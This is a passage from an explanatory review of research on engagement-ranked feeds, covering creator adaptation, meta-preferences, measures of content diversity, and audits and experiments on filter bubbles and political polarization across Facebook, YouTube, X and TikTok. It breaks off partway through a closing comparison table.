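A feed can also change what content is available. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, and people who post learn which ones spread. This gradually changes the supply of information for everyone.

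Suppose a watchmaker posts a quiet repair video and another accusing a famous brand of overcharging, and the accusation reaches ten times as many people. The watchmaker may make more accusations, even without enjoying them. A viewer interested in restoration then sees more quarrels because fewer new repair videos are available, even if the feed's estimate of that viewer's interests hasn't changed.

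Experiments that change some people's feeds would mostly miss this effect. If researchers switch half of their participants to a chronological feed, both halves still see posts by creators who have adapted to ranking. Clementson argues that mixed findings about short-term persuasion are therefore compatible with serious risks to the wider supply of information. This is a good reason not to generalise from a null result for individuals to the whole system, but it isn't evidence that the supply has got worse. To test that, researchers would need to track what creators post before and after a change in ranking, and preferably compare them with creators the change didn't affect.

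*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, formally models a related loop in which people's behaviour determines how visible a post becomes and its visibility affects their behaviour. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. That could happen even with a fixed supply of posts, and creators who noticed the amplification would have a reason to post more misinformation.

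Lucherini and colleagues added adaptive creators to their version of the Chaney simulation. Each creator began by making a wide variety of items and then moved towards whatever people had recently chosen. Creators narrowed their output under every recommender, including the random one, but most of all when recommendations followed popularity or friends' choices. The narrowing itself follows from the assumption that creators chase past success, so the differences between recommenders are more informative. The overall supply can stay varied even if each creator specialises. The restoration viewer would benefit if one watchmaker dropped the accusations and another dropped the repairs, as long as the feed could distinguish between them.

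Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz argue in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that platforms neglect these effects because they choose the best posts for each user separately. This works well if the supply of posts is fixed. But suppose a bookbinder needs 1,000 viewers a month to keep making videos, and is the best match for only 900. Those 900 each get a value of 10 from the videos and would get 4 from their next best option. A feed that chooses for each user separately sends only those 900, so the bookbinder gives up and those viewers lose 5,400 in total. Sending another 100 people, who would get 9 from the bookbinder and 10 from something else, would keep the videos going and reduce the value those people get by only 100 in total.

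The example is invented, but it matters for uncommon tastes such as patient repair, where creators may have small audiences. Boutilier and colleagues, who work at Google, say that few if any large platforms optimise across the whole system in this way. Doing so would also mean giving some people slightly worse recommendations to benefit others, and somebody would have to decide how much of that is fair.

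### Asking people what they want to like

If feeds inevitably influence preferences, a platform needs a way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Carroll and colleagues treated the changes that would occur under random recommendations as safe and penalised departures from them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people sometimes want a recommender to change them. One of these two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. The restoration viewer might want to develop a taste for bookbinding, and a system that penalised every departure from random drift would discourage this.

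One proposal is to consult users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys quarrels about watch prices but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, unlike someone who enjoys restorations and is glad of it. People may also care about how their preferences change. A viewer might be happy to grow fond of bookbinding by learning about it, but object if an app caused this by exploiting their boredom late at night.

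Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before showing people something likely to change their preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them and ask whether they accept it. Instagram's editable list of interests is close to the second suggestion, but people use it to choose which posts they want rather than which tastes they want to have.

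Getting users' consent to changes in their interests would be hard in practice. The platform would have to predict how a video will affect someone, and a single video usually has little effect. A viewer might agree to watch each of a hundred videos of people quarrelling without ever agreeing to become someone who enjoys quarrels. Asking about the whole series would make more sense, but the platform would then need to know in advance how the series would change the viewer.

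It is also unclear how much authority meta-preferences should have. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone may feel vaguely that they ought to prefer documentaries but get more pleasure from comedies, and a feed that enforced the vague feeling would serve them badly. A platform can't avoid the problem by asking what the person would want after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people believe their truest preferences emerge in more emotional moments, so choosing calm reflection as the standard is itself a meta-preference.

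Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but they accept that a recommender might change them too. Suppose that after a year of quarrel videos, the restoration viewer enjoys them and has come to think that every watch owner should follow the disputes. If the platform asked now, the viewer would approve of the change, though they would have refused it a year ago. The platform could hold the feed to the earlier answer, but people also revise their aims for good reasons, and the same rule would restrict the feed of someone who had spent the year learning to love bookbinding.

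## Whether ranking narrows what people see

The re-weighting calculation for watches and cookware showed how a feed could narrow sharply while the viewer's tastes stayed the same, but not how often this happens on real platforms, where people also follow friends, search for things and get bored. To measure that, researchers have to record what people see and compare it with what they would otherwise have seen.

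Pariser's case is strongest where the filtering is invisible. Someone who buys a left-wing newspaper knows its politics and can guess what it leaves out. A feed, however, might drop a conservative cousin's posts after the reader has scrolled past them for a few weeks. The reader never chose to stop hearing from the cousin, and may assume that the cousin has stopped posting or that few people share the cousin's opinions. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, a 2026 paper on recommender design, describes the thesis that personalisation narrows what people see as having "held up well empirically".

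Sceptics reply that people narrow what they see without any help from ranking. Researchers from Oxford, Stanford and Microsoft studied 50,000 American news readers in 2013 and found that most online news reading came from people going straight to mainstream sites, often on one side of politics. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, which combined browsing histories with surveys in Europe and the US, found that people were much more selective about political news than about other news, especially in the articles they spent longest on. Sceptics add that a ranked feed can show people sources they would never have looked for. If all of someone's friends vote the same way, an unfiltered feed of their posts will be one-sided, and the only dissent may come from strangers' posts that the algorithm has added.

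### How to measure variety

The simplest measure of variety, coverage, is the number of topics that appear in a feed. It treats a topic that fills half the feed the same as one that appears once. Entropy also takes account of each topic's share:

entropy = −Σ share × log₂(share)

A feed split evenly among four topics has an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If one topic has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the entropy is only about 0.85 bits. Bits are hard to picture, so researchers often convert them into an effective number of topics, which is 2 to the power of the entropy. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains that this is the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse. The even feed has four effective topics and the uneven one has 1.8, although both cover four topics.

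Suppose the restoration viewer's feed has equal shares of watches, pans, chisels and old books, and every video shows somebody restoring one. Its topic entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible with four topics. If the videos were labelled by what draws the viewer instead of by topic, they would all have the same label and the entropy would be zero. Conversely, a feed that shows only watches has zero topic entropy, but it might serve a taste for repair, an interest in naval history and a plan to buy a present.

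Among other requirements for a good diversity measure, *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) says that diversity should fall as types become more alike. Ordinary entropy ignores similarity, but the Vendi Score calculates entropy from the eigenvalues of a table of similarities, in place of the topic shares. If every pair of the four restoration topics had a similarity of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, the eigenvalues would be 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The feed would then count as 1.8 effective topics, the same as the lopsided one. The result depends on how similarity is measured, though. A score based on subject would treat a watch and a book as very different, so detecting this kind of narrowing requires a model of the underlying interest.

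The result can also depend on how content is labelled and how a bubble is defined. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that the bubble looks stronger as the categories get finer. If the only label is "hobbies", a feed that goes from many hobbies to just watches shows no measured narrowing. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) counts users as being in a bubble if they have seen fewer categories than the median user. Under that definition, the same users would still be in a bubble if everyone saw twice as many categories.

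None of these measures directly addresses Pariser's political worry. A feed divided equally between watches, football, cookery and one party's campaign videos has four effective topics but no opposing opinions. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity, meaning variety of any kind, from normative diversity, which concerns democratic aims such as including alternative voices.

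### Narrower than what?

By any measure, a feed is narrow only in comparison with something else. If 12% of the political posts in a person's ranked feed disagree with their views, to use an invented figure, that percentage alone doesn't show whether the feed is narrow.

| Baseline | Posts that disagree | What the comparison tests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts from the whole platform | 40% | How far the feed differs from what everyone posts | Hardly anyone would want to read this feed |
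| Newest posts from followed accounts | 10% | What ranking and added posts change | The platform may have suggested whom to follow |
| Posts the person chooses to open | 8% | Whether the feed is more one-sided than the person | People choose from what the platform offers |

The same feed is much narrower than the random one but slightly wider than the other two, so both Pariser's supporters and the sceptics could cite the result.

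Researchers most often use the chronological feed as a baseline because they can often obtain it, but that feed depends on which accounts a person follows, and ranking can change those choices. In a seven-week experiment on X, described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), some people began following conservative activists while using the ranked feed and kept following them after switching to the chronological one. Comparing those people's two feeds after the switch would miss that part of the algorithm's effect.

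### Facebook before recommended posts took over

The best records of what real people saw come from Facebook, but they are old. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic examined data from 2014 on 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics. According to Facebook's (2015) summary, 29.5% of the hard news that people's friends shared cut across political lines, compared with 28.9% of the news that appeared in their feeds and 24.9% of the news they clicked on. In relative terms, ranking therefore reduced the cross-cutting share by about 2%, and people's clicks reduced it by a further 14%.

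People are more likely to click on posts near the top, so some of the 14% could also be due to ranking. That possibility weakens the sceptics' reading that people matter more than algorithms. The study also took each person's friends as given. Messing, who worked at Facebook at the time, later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that this left out the possible influence of Facebook's friend suggestions.

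*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) covered all active adult users in the US in the summer of 2020. A Facebook classifier estimated the politics of users and of the friends, Pages and groups whose posts they saw. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Posts counted as like-minded because of their source, whatever their subject, so a conservative user's like-minded content could include a conservative relative's holiday photos. Most of this content wasn't political, since news and posts about politics each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

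These figures show that feeds were lopsided, but they don't explain why. To look for ranking's contribution, González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, compared the political news that 208 million users could have seen with what they did see. They measured segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same news, to 1, where they see none of the same news. They reported that segregation was higher in the news people saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with.

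In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing objected that the rise in segregation after ranking depended on grouping stories by website. Suppose a video site hosts one video that only liberals watch and another that only conservatives watch, with equal audiences. Segregation is 0 when the videos are grouped by website, because the site's audience is evenly mixed, but 1 when each page is measured separately. When González-Bailón and colleagues analysed individual pages, segregation was higher throughout, but ranking made no meaningful difference to the overall figure.

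In their reply, González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out that the overall figure hid opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in the news shared by users and Pages but greatly reduced it in the news shared in groups. They added that a separate measure, the distance between the two audiences, rose after ranking even for individual pages.

The two sides also read an experiment by Guess and colleagues differently. Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's ranking showed people more posts from like-minded sources overall, but less political content from them. Messing stressed the political posts, while González-Bailón and Lazer stressed the total. Messing is more convincing about average segregation, because website averages hide what the measure is meant to detect. But an average of zero doesn't rule out narrowing for someone who gets most of their news from friends and Pages. Facebook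 has added many posts from accounts people don't follow since 2020, so these results may not describe its feed today.

### YouTube compared with people's own viewing

Researchers outside a company can rarely see both what it recommended and what the person would have chosen anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) approximates this comparison using the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel. The sample deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each account. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar,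 and one took a random video from the homepage.

When a person watched mostly centrist news, the four accounts saw similarly moderate videos. For far-right viewers, the accounts that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers. A test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

The researchers also had accounts with a far-right viewing history start watching what a moderate user watched. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a moderate viewer's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. Users can therefore weaken such a bubble quickly by changing what they watch, though it may persist for those who see no reason to change.

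This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations weren't pushing heavy partisans toward more partisan videos in early 2023. It applies only to viewing on computers and to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The baseline is also not fully independent of the recommendations, because the people in the panel had been using YouTube with them all along, and some of the videos they "chose" must have been recommended to them. A less partisan feed can also be less varied. An account that drifted from partisan news to football highlights would count as less partisan even if its videos covered fewer subjects.

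### X compared with a chronological feed

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 automated accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. In each account, the language model GPT-4o played one of 14 invented people and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account used both the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

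| Kind of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | −1% (not significant) | −17% |
| Toxic | +80% | −4% (not significant) |

The ranked feed narrowed what right-leaning accounts saw, as Pariser described, showing them more from their own side and less from the other. It widened what left-leaning accounts saw, with more from the other side and about as much from their own. The wider exposure may not have been an improvement, since toxic posts also became much more common in their feeds. That fits the view that the main fault of engagement ranking is that it shows people strangers they can't stand.

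These percentages are relative changes from a small base. Across all accounts, right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% of the chronological feed to about 18.4% of the ranked one. The chronological feed wasn't a neutral baseline, because each account had chosen whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. The ranked feed also included posts from people the account didn't follow, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ordering posts from the effect of adding new ones.

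### Short-video feeds over time

TikTok does not centre on a comparable following list, so researchers usually compare an account's later recommendations with its earlier ones. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) trained 68 new accounts to show an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the idea that the Earth is flat. All but four accounts took one side of their topic. Each account then ran on TikTok's main feed for about an hour a day, for up to 15 days. It watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched its topic and, if it had one, its side, and skipped nearly everything else after a second or two.

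As a neutral comparison, the researchers also had most accounts watch any cooking videos that appeared in their feeds. When they trained an account on both cooking and a polarising topic, about 70% of its feed soon matched those interests, but the matching videos were mostly about cooking. Almost none of the feed was about the polarising topic, even after a second round of training.

Other accounts had trained on a polarising topic alone. Over 15 days, each group of eight saw very different numbers of videos about its topic:

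| Topic | Videos seen |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat Earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking eventually dominated the feeds in the first three groups. Political videos remained common in the political group's feeds, and for most of the period only 10% to 20% of the videos in those feeds had nothing to do with politics or cooking. So TikTok narrowed all of these feeds, but usually towards cooking. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, because hashtags about vaccines are roughly as popular as those about US politics.

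The political accounts saw mostly their own side, but they had skipped every opposing video, so this is weak evidence about whether TikTok would hide opposing views from a more curious person. The four accounts that hadn't taken a side are more informative because they liked videos from both sides. Their political videos were mostly left-leaning, and the left-leaning share rose from about 85% to 90%. But the audit had no random sample of TikTok's political videos, so the tilt could reflect what people were posting in January 2026. Audits from around the 2024 election had found a tilt to the right.

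To make automated accounts behave more like particular people, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, recorded two volunteers using short-video apps, had an AI system interview them about their habits, and trained a model to imitate each one. They ran the imitations on new accounts on the Chinese platform Bilibili and counted the categories in each run of 50 videos. After 800 videos, the count had fallen by 20% for one imitation and 40% for the other.

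They also tested how readily feeds respond to a change in behaviour, on Bilibili, Kuaishou and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. After 400 videos, each imitation reversed its habits for another 400, lingering on what it would have skipped. A score of 0 means the mix of categories stayed the same, and 1 means it changed completely. Bilibili scored 0.34 and 0.27 for the two imitations, Kuaishou 0.27 and 0.24, and Douyin 0.29 and 0.11. Douyin's feed seems to have adapted slowly to one imitation's new habits. But no control account carried on as before, so some of the change might have happened anyway. Two volunteers are also too few to rank the platforms.

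Variety would also fall on a new account with any working recommender, because the system starts with no data about the person and has to try many subjects. If variety never fell, the system wouldn't be personalising at all. The filter-bubble claim depends on where the narrowing stops, and 800 videos is only a few weeks' viewing for many people.

Data from real users suggest that ranking is far from showing people only what they already like, at least early on. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues studied 9.2 million video views from records that 347 people had obtained from TikTok and donated. They classed a video as exploiting a known interest if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one the person had recently liked. By this standard, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos exploited known interests. The rest may include some personalisation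 that hashtags don't reveal. For example, a video about restoring a pan, recommended because of one about restoring a watch, could easily be counted as unrelated to the person's known interests.

### What automated accounts can show

Automated accounts are good for isolating causes. Morosini and colleagues gave accounts identical instructions but different apparent ages, genders or locations, which nobody could do with real people. On average, these details made little difference to the feeds. But 26 of 252 separate comparisons were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, which suggests that X used the details differently for different kinds of user.

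Audits that use simulated users are poor at showing what most people experience. The imitations in *PersonaAct* predicted viewing times better than an untrained model did, but for one volunteer, who watched videos for 7.8 seconds on average, the typical error was still 5.1 seconds. Pecher and colleagues' accounts never lost interest in recipes or watched an opponent's video out of curiosity. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism of such audits, that algorithms largely reflect what they have learned from users' behaviour. An account that behaves unrealistically may therefore get an unrealistic feed.

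*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits and got different results. Earlier researchers had found that following a creator affected recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did. When they requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, although the viewing histories were nearly complete. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same problem. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so their accounts' likes may not have counted, though their viewing probably did.

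Chance and the choice of measure also affect how similar feeds appear. Two of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts behaved identically, yet the hashtags on their videos were only about 10% similar. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, accounts in different countries looked almost completely different. On a lenient measure, they were around 65% similar, while accounts in the same country were 80% to 90% similar.

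Records from real people avoid the artificial behaviour but usually lack a comparison. As Hosseinmardi and colleagues note, browsing panels record what people clicked on, not what the platform offered them. The most convincing designs combine the two approaches, as their study did, or randomly assign real users to different feeds.

### Which kinds of narrowing are well supported

The best-supported claim is that short-video feeds show an account more of the subjects it has engaged with than a new account would see. Audits have found this on TikTok and Bilibili, and the donated TikTok records show substantial personalisation among real people. No study has shown that these feeds offer less variety than the same people would have chosen for themselves.

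The evidence that ranking hides opposing political views is much more mixed. The clearest case is X in late 2024, where ranking showed right-leaning accounts fewer opposing views than a chronological feed did, but showed left-leaning accounts more. On Facebook in 2020, people saw far more from like-minded sources than from opposing ones, but ranking added little to the average segregation already present in the news available to them. On YouTube in 2023, recommendations were less partisan than what heavy partisans had been watching. Pariser was right that feeds can filter political content without users being told, but whether users see more or fewer opposing views depends on the platform, the year and the user.

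No one has yet measured whether ranking narrows the range of underlying interests a feed serves. These studies sorted posts by subject, hashtag, source or political leaning, so if a feed had shown the restoration viewer only patient repair across forty different topics, all of them would have counted it as varied.

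## Whether feeds change political views

Even where ranking hides opposing views, it may not change what anyone believes. Records of what people saw can't show whether it does. Heavy viewers of partisan videos tend to hold partisan opinions, but they may have held those opinions first and chosen the videos to match. To test whether feeds change opinions, researchers have to change people's feeds at random and ask about their politics afterwards.

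Pariser's supporters have good reason to expect feeds to change political views, because someone who sees only one side's arguments has nothing to weigh them against and may conclude that no sensible person disagrees. Sceptics can reply that most adults settled their political loyalties long ago, hear about politics from many other sources, and scroll past most posts in a second or two.

The experiments look for different kinds of change. A person's opinions may move to the left or right. They may also become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, which researchers call ideological polarization. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

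### Slanted recommendations in a single sitting

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans. The first was about gun control and the others were about the minimum wage. In the first three, people watched an opening video and then chose each further video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Each person's recommendations were either balanced, with two videos from each side, or slanted, with three from the same side as the video they had just watched. People with clear opinions started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

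Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. With slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The researchers scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and had enough participants to detect differences of about 0.02 to 0.04. They compared the two kinds of recommendations in four groups in each of the three experiments, and ten of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference in opinions.

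Both exceptions were in the third experiment. Slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue, so both may be due to chance. But the third experiment had the most usable participants, 2,715 compared with about 1,700 in each of the others, so a small effect remains possible.

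The slant was also weaker than it sounds. Because the recommendations followed the side of the last video, a single choice from the other side reversed them. For someone choosing at random, the chance that the kth choice was on the same side as the opening video was

½ + ½ × (½)ᵏ

That gives 75%, 63%, 56% and 53% over the four choices. The average is 62%, compared with 50% for balanced recommendations, a difference of about half a video per person.

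The fourth experiment was a stronger test. It showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more so, to imitate the "rabbit hole" that critics accuse YouTube of creating. Making the videos steadily more extreme made no detectable difference. But moderates who watched a conservative series ended up modestly more conservative than those who watched a liberal one, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could detect it.

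In the first three experiments, people watched for about 23 minutes on average, much longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found in a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal. That is still very short compared with years of using YouTube, and the researchers don't rule out slow effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, found more support for Pariser. They gave 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the US a choice of news articles about migration. Earlier ratings by other readers showed which articles appealed to people on the left, in the centre and on the right. One recommender suggested articles that people with similar politics had liked. A balanced one took half its suggestions from those articles and half from other groups' favourites. A control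 version chose at random. Each person read a handful of articles in one sitting.

In both countries, the like-minded recommender made moderates' opinions on migration slightly more extreme than random selection did, on a scale from 0 (in the middle on every question) to 3 (at the far end). The results imply an effect of 0.13 in Germany and 0.14 in the US for someone exactly in the political centre, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The published effect is 0.17 in both countries, but that is for someone with a political extremity of 0, and the political extremity scale starts at 1. The effect seems to fade among people further from the centre, though that pattern isn't statistically significant.

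The balanced recommender makes this result harder to interpret. In most groups, its users read about as many articles favoured by their own side as users of the like-minded recommender did. German left-wingers averaged 2.82 and 2.84 such articles out of five, compared with 1.22 under random selection. If those articles made opinions more extreme, both recommenders should have had similar effects, but the balanced one had no significant effect on ideological polarization. Its estimated effects were positive, at 0.08 and 0.05, so the two recommenders' effects may differ less than the significance tests suggest.

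Like-minded recommendations didn't change affective polarization in either country. In Germany, the balanced recommender reduced it by about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale for people in the centre, but seems to have raised it slightly among people with the most extreme views.

### Taking ranking away on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on real feeds took place around the 2020 US election, when outside academics worked with Meta. Guess and colleagues moved some users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

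Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly. In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, they kept the ranked feed but showed some of them about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources for three months. Neither affective polarisation nor the extremity of people's opinions changed measurably, though both should have fallen if like-minded posts were polarising people.

The chronological-feed experiment is weaker evidence about bubbles because removing ranking changes many things at once. Ludwig and colleagues point out that people's feeds became more varied but also contained more news from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled out. According to The Decoder, the projects could test only changes that Meta had approved beforehand. This restricted the questions the researchers could ask, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

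Both experiments also started with people who were already used to a ranked feed, so the results show the effect of removing or adjusting ranking. That may differ from the effect ranking had when those people first encountered it.

### Switching ranking on and off on X

In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between its ranked and chronological feeds, so researchers could test both directions without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The experiment therefore produced four groups:

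| Outcome at the end | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
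| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The first two columns show the effect of switching ranking on, and the last two show the effect of switching it off. People who switched to the ranked feed ended up more conservative on all three political questions. Those who switched away from it ended up much the same as those who kept it.

Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions on policy and current events into one index and estimated both effects together:

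attitude = α + β₁ × (switched on) + β₂ × (switched off) + β₃ × (started on the ranked feed) + adjustments for personal characteristics

Each bracket equals 1 for people it describes and 0 for everyone else. If ranking affected opinions only while it was on, switching it off would undo the effect of switching it on, and β₂ would equal −β₁. The researchers estimated β₁ at 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. A full reversal would therefore have made β₂ −0.12, but the estimate was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.02 and −0.12, which is nearly three times its standard error.

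Switching the algorithmic feed on or off did not change affective polarization or which party people identified with. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The results apply to fairly active users of one platform in one summer, and the estimated effect of switching the algorithmic feed on is based on only the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed.

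### Why the effect might outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation is that ranking changes which accounts people follow. Suppose someone follows 40 accounts, including two run by conservative activists. The ranked feed shows them posts by other conservative activists, and they follow three more. If they then return to the chronological feed, it contains posts by five activists instead of two. Switching ranking off therefore doesn't restore the feed they would have had if it had never been on.

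The researchers found some direct evidence for this. Some participants had started on the chronological feed and then spent the seven weeks on the ranked one. Their chronological feeds, which the researchers collected, contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This evidence comes from the minority of participants who agreed to run a browser extension. The explanation also fits experiments in which people left Facebook altogether and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed. One such experiment, in 2018, reduced political polarization.

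If the explanation is right, Meta's chronological-feed experiment couldn't show that ranking has no political effect, because participants may have kept seeing accounts that ranking had introduced years earlier. The null result is equally compatible with a lasting effect that occurred before the experiment and with no effect at all.

However, the accounts people followed may explain only part of why the effects on X persisted. Switching ranking on increased the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, but lowered the share with a positive view of Zelensky by 7.4 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them. Still, opinions can also last without reinforcement. Researchers could separate the two explanations by switching ranking off for everyone and, for a random half, also hiding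 the accounts they had started following while it was on.

The asymmetry could also arise because the two comparisons involved different people. Only someone who had been using the chronological feed could have ranking switched on, and these users were older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead people both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to a ranked one. No participant had ranking switched on and then off again, which would have been the most direct test.

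### Hostile posts and feelings about opponents

One experiment on X did change affective polarization, by moving particular posts instead of replacing the whole feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Below, "hostile posts" means posts with at least four of these features.

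The extension did not change any feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra hostile posts to other people's, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
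| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The confidence intervals for warmth almost reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. The two results are more convincing together because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and short surveys inside the feed produced similar answers. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

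Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in affective polarization in the US, but that national average moves slowly. Two points on a 100-point scale is a small change for an individual, and nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the following day. The changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey.

An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this shows that hostility matters more than one-sidedness, and says that interventions which "simply adjust ideological exposure often do little". The other experiments largely support this view. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts, while Liu and colleagues and Ludwig and colleagues increased like-minded recommendations, and none found a clear change in affective polarization. Hostile posts may also distort people's ideas about others. In the Bluesky experiment that Northwestern University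 described, an engagement feed made people worse at perceiving social norms.

There are two complications. The hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added came from the participants' own side, so adding them exposed people to more posts they were likely to agree with as well as more hostility. The half of the experiment that removed hostile posts is therefore better evidence of the effect of hostility. Also, when Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts on Facebook, people saw less uncivil language, but their feelings about opponents didn't improve. The kind of hostility may matter, since uncivil language includes plenty of swearing that has nothing to do with parties.

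The null result for affective polarization in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is easier to reconcile with this result. Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's engagement feed was more hostile than its chronological feed, but both contain hostile posts, so switching between them probably changes exposure much less than removing nine in ten hostile posts.

### Length of exposure and choice of platform

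If feeds change people slowly, short experiments will miss the effect. The results so far don't follow such a simple pattern:

| Experiment | Time with the changed feed | Political opinions | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu: slanted videos | About 23 minutes | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Ludwig: like-minded news | One sitting | Slightly more extreme among moderates | No change |
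| Piccardi: hostile posts | 7 days | Not the main outcome | About 2 points either way |
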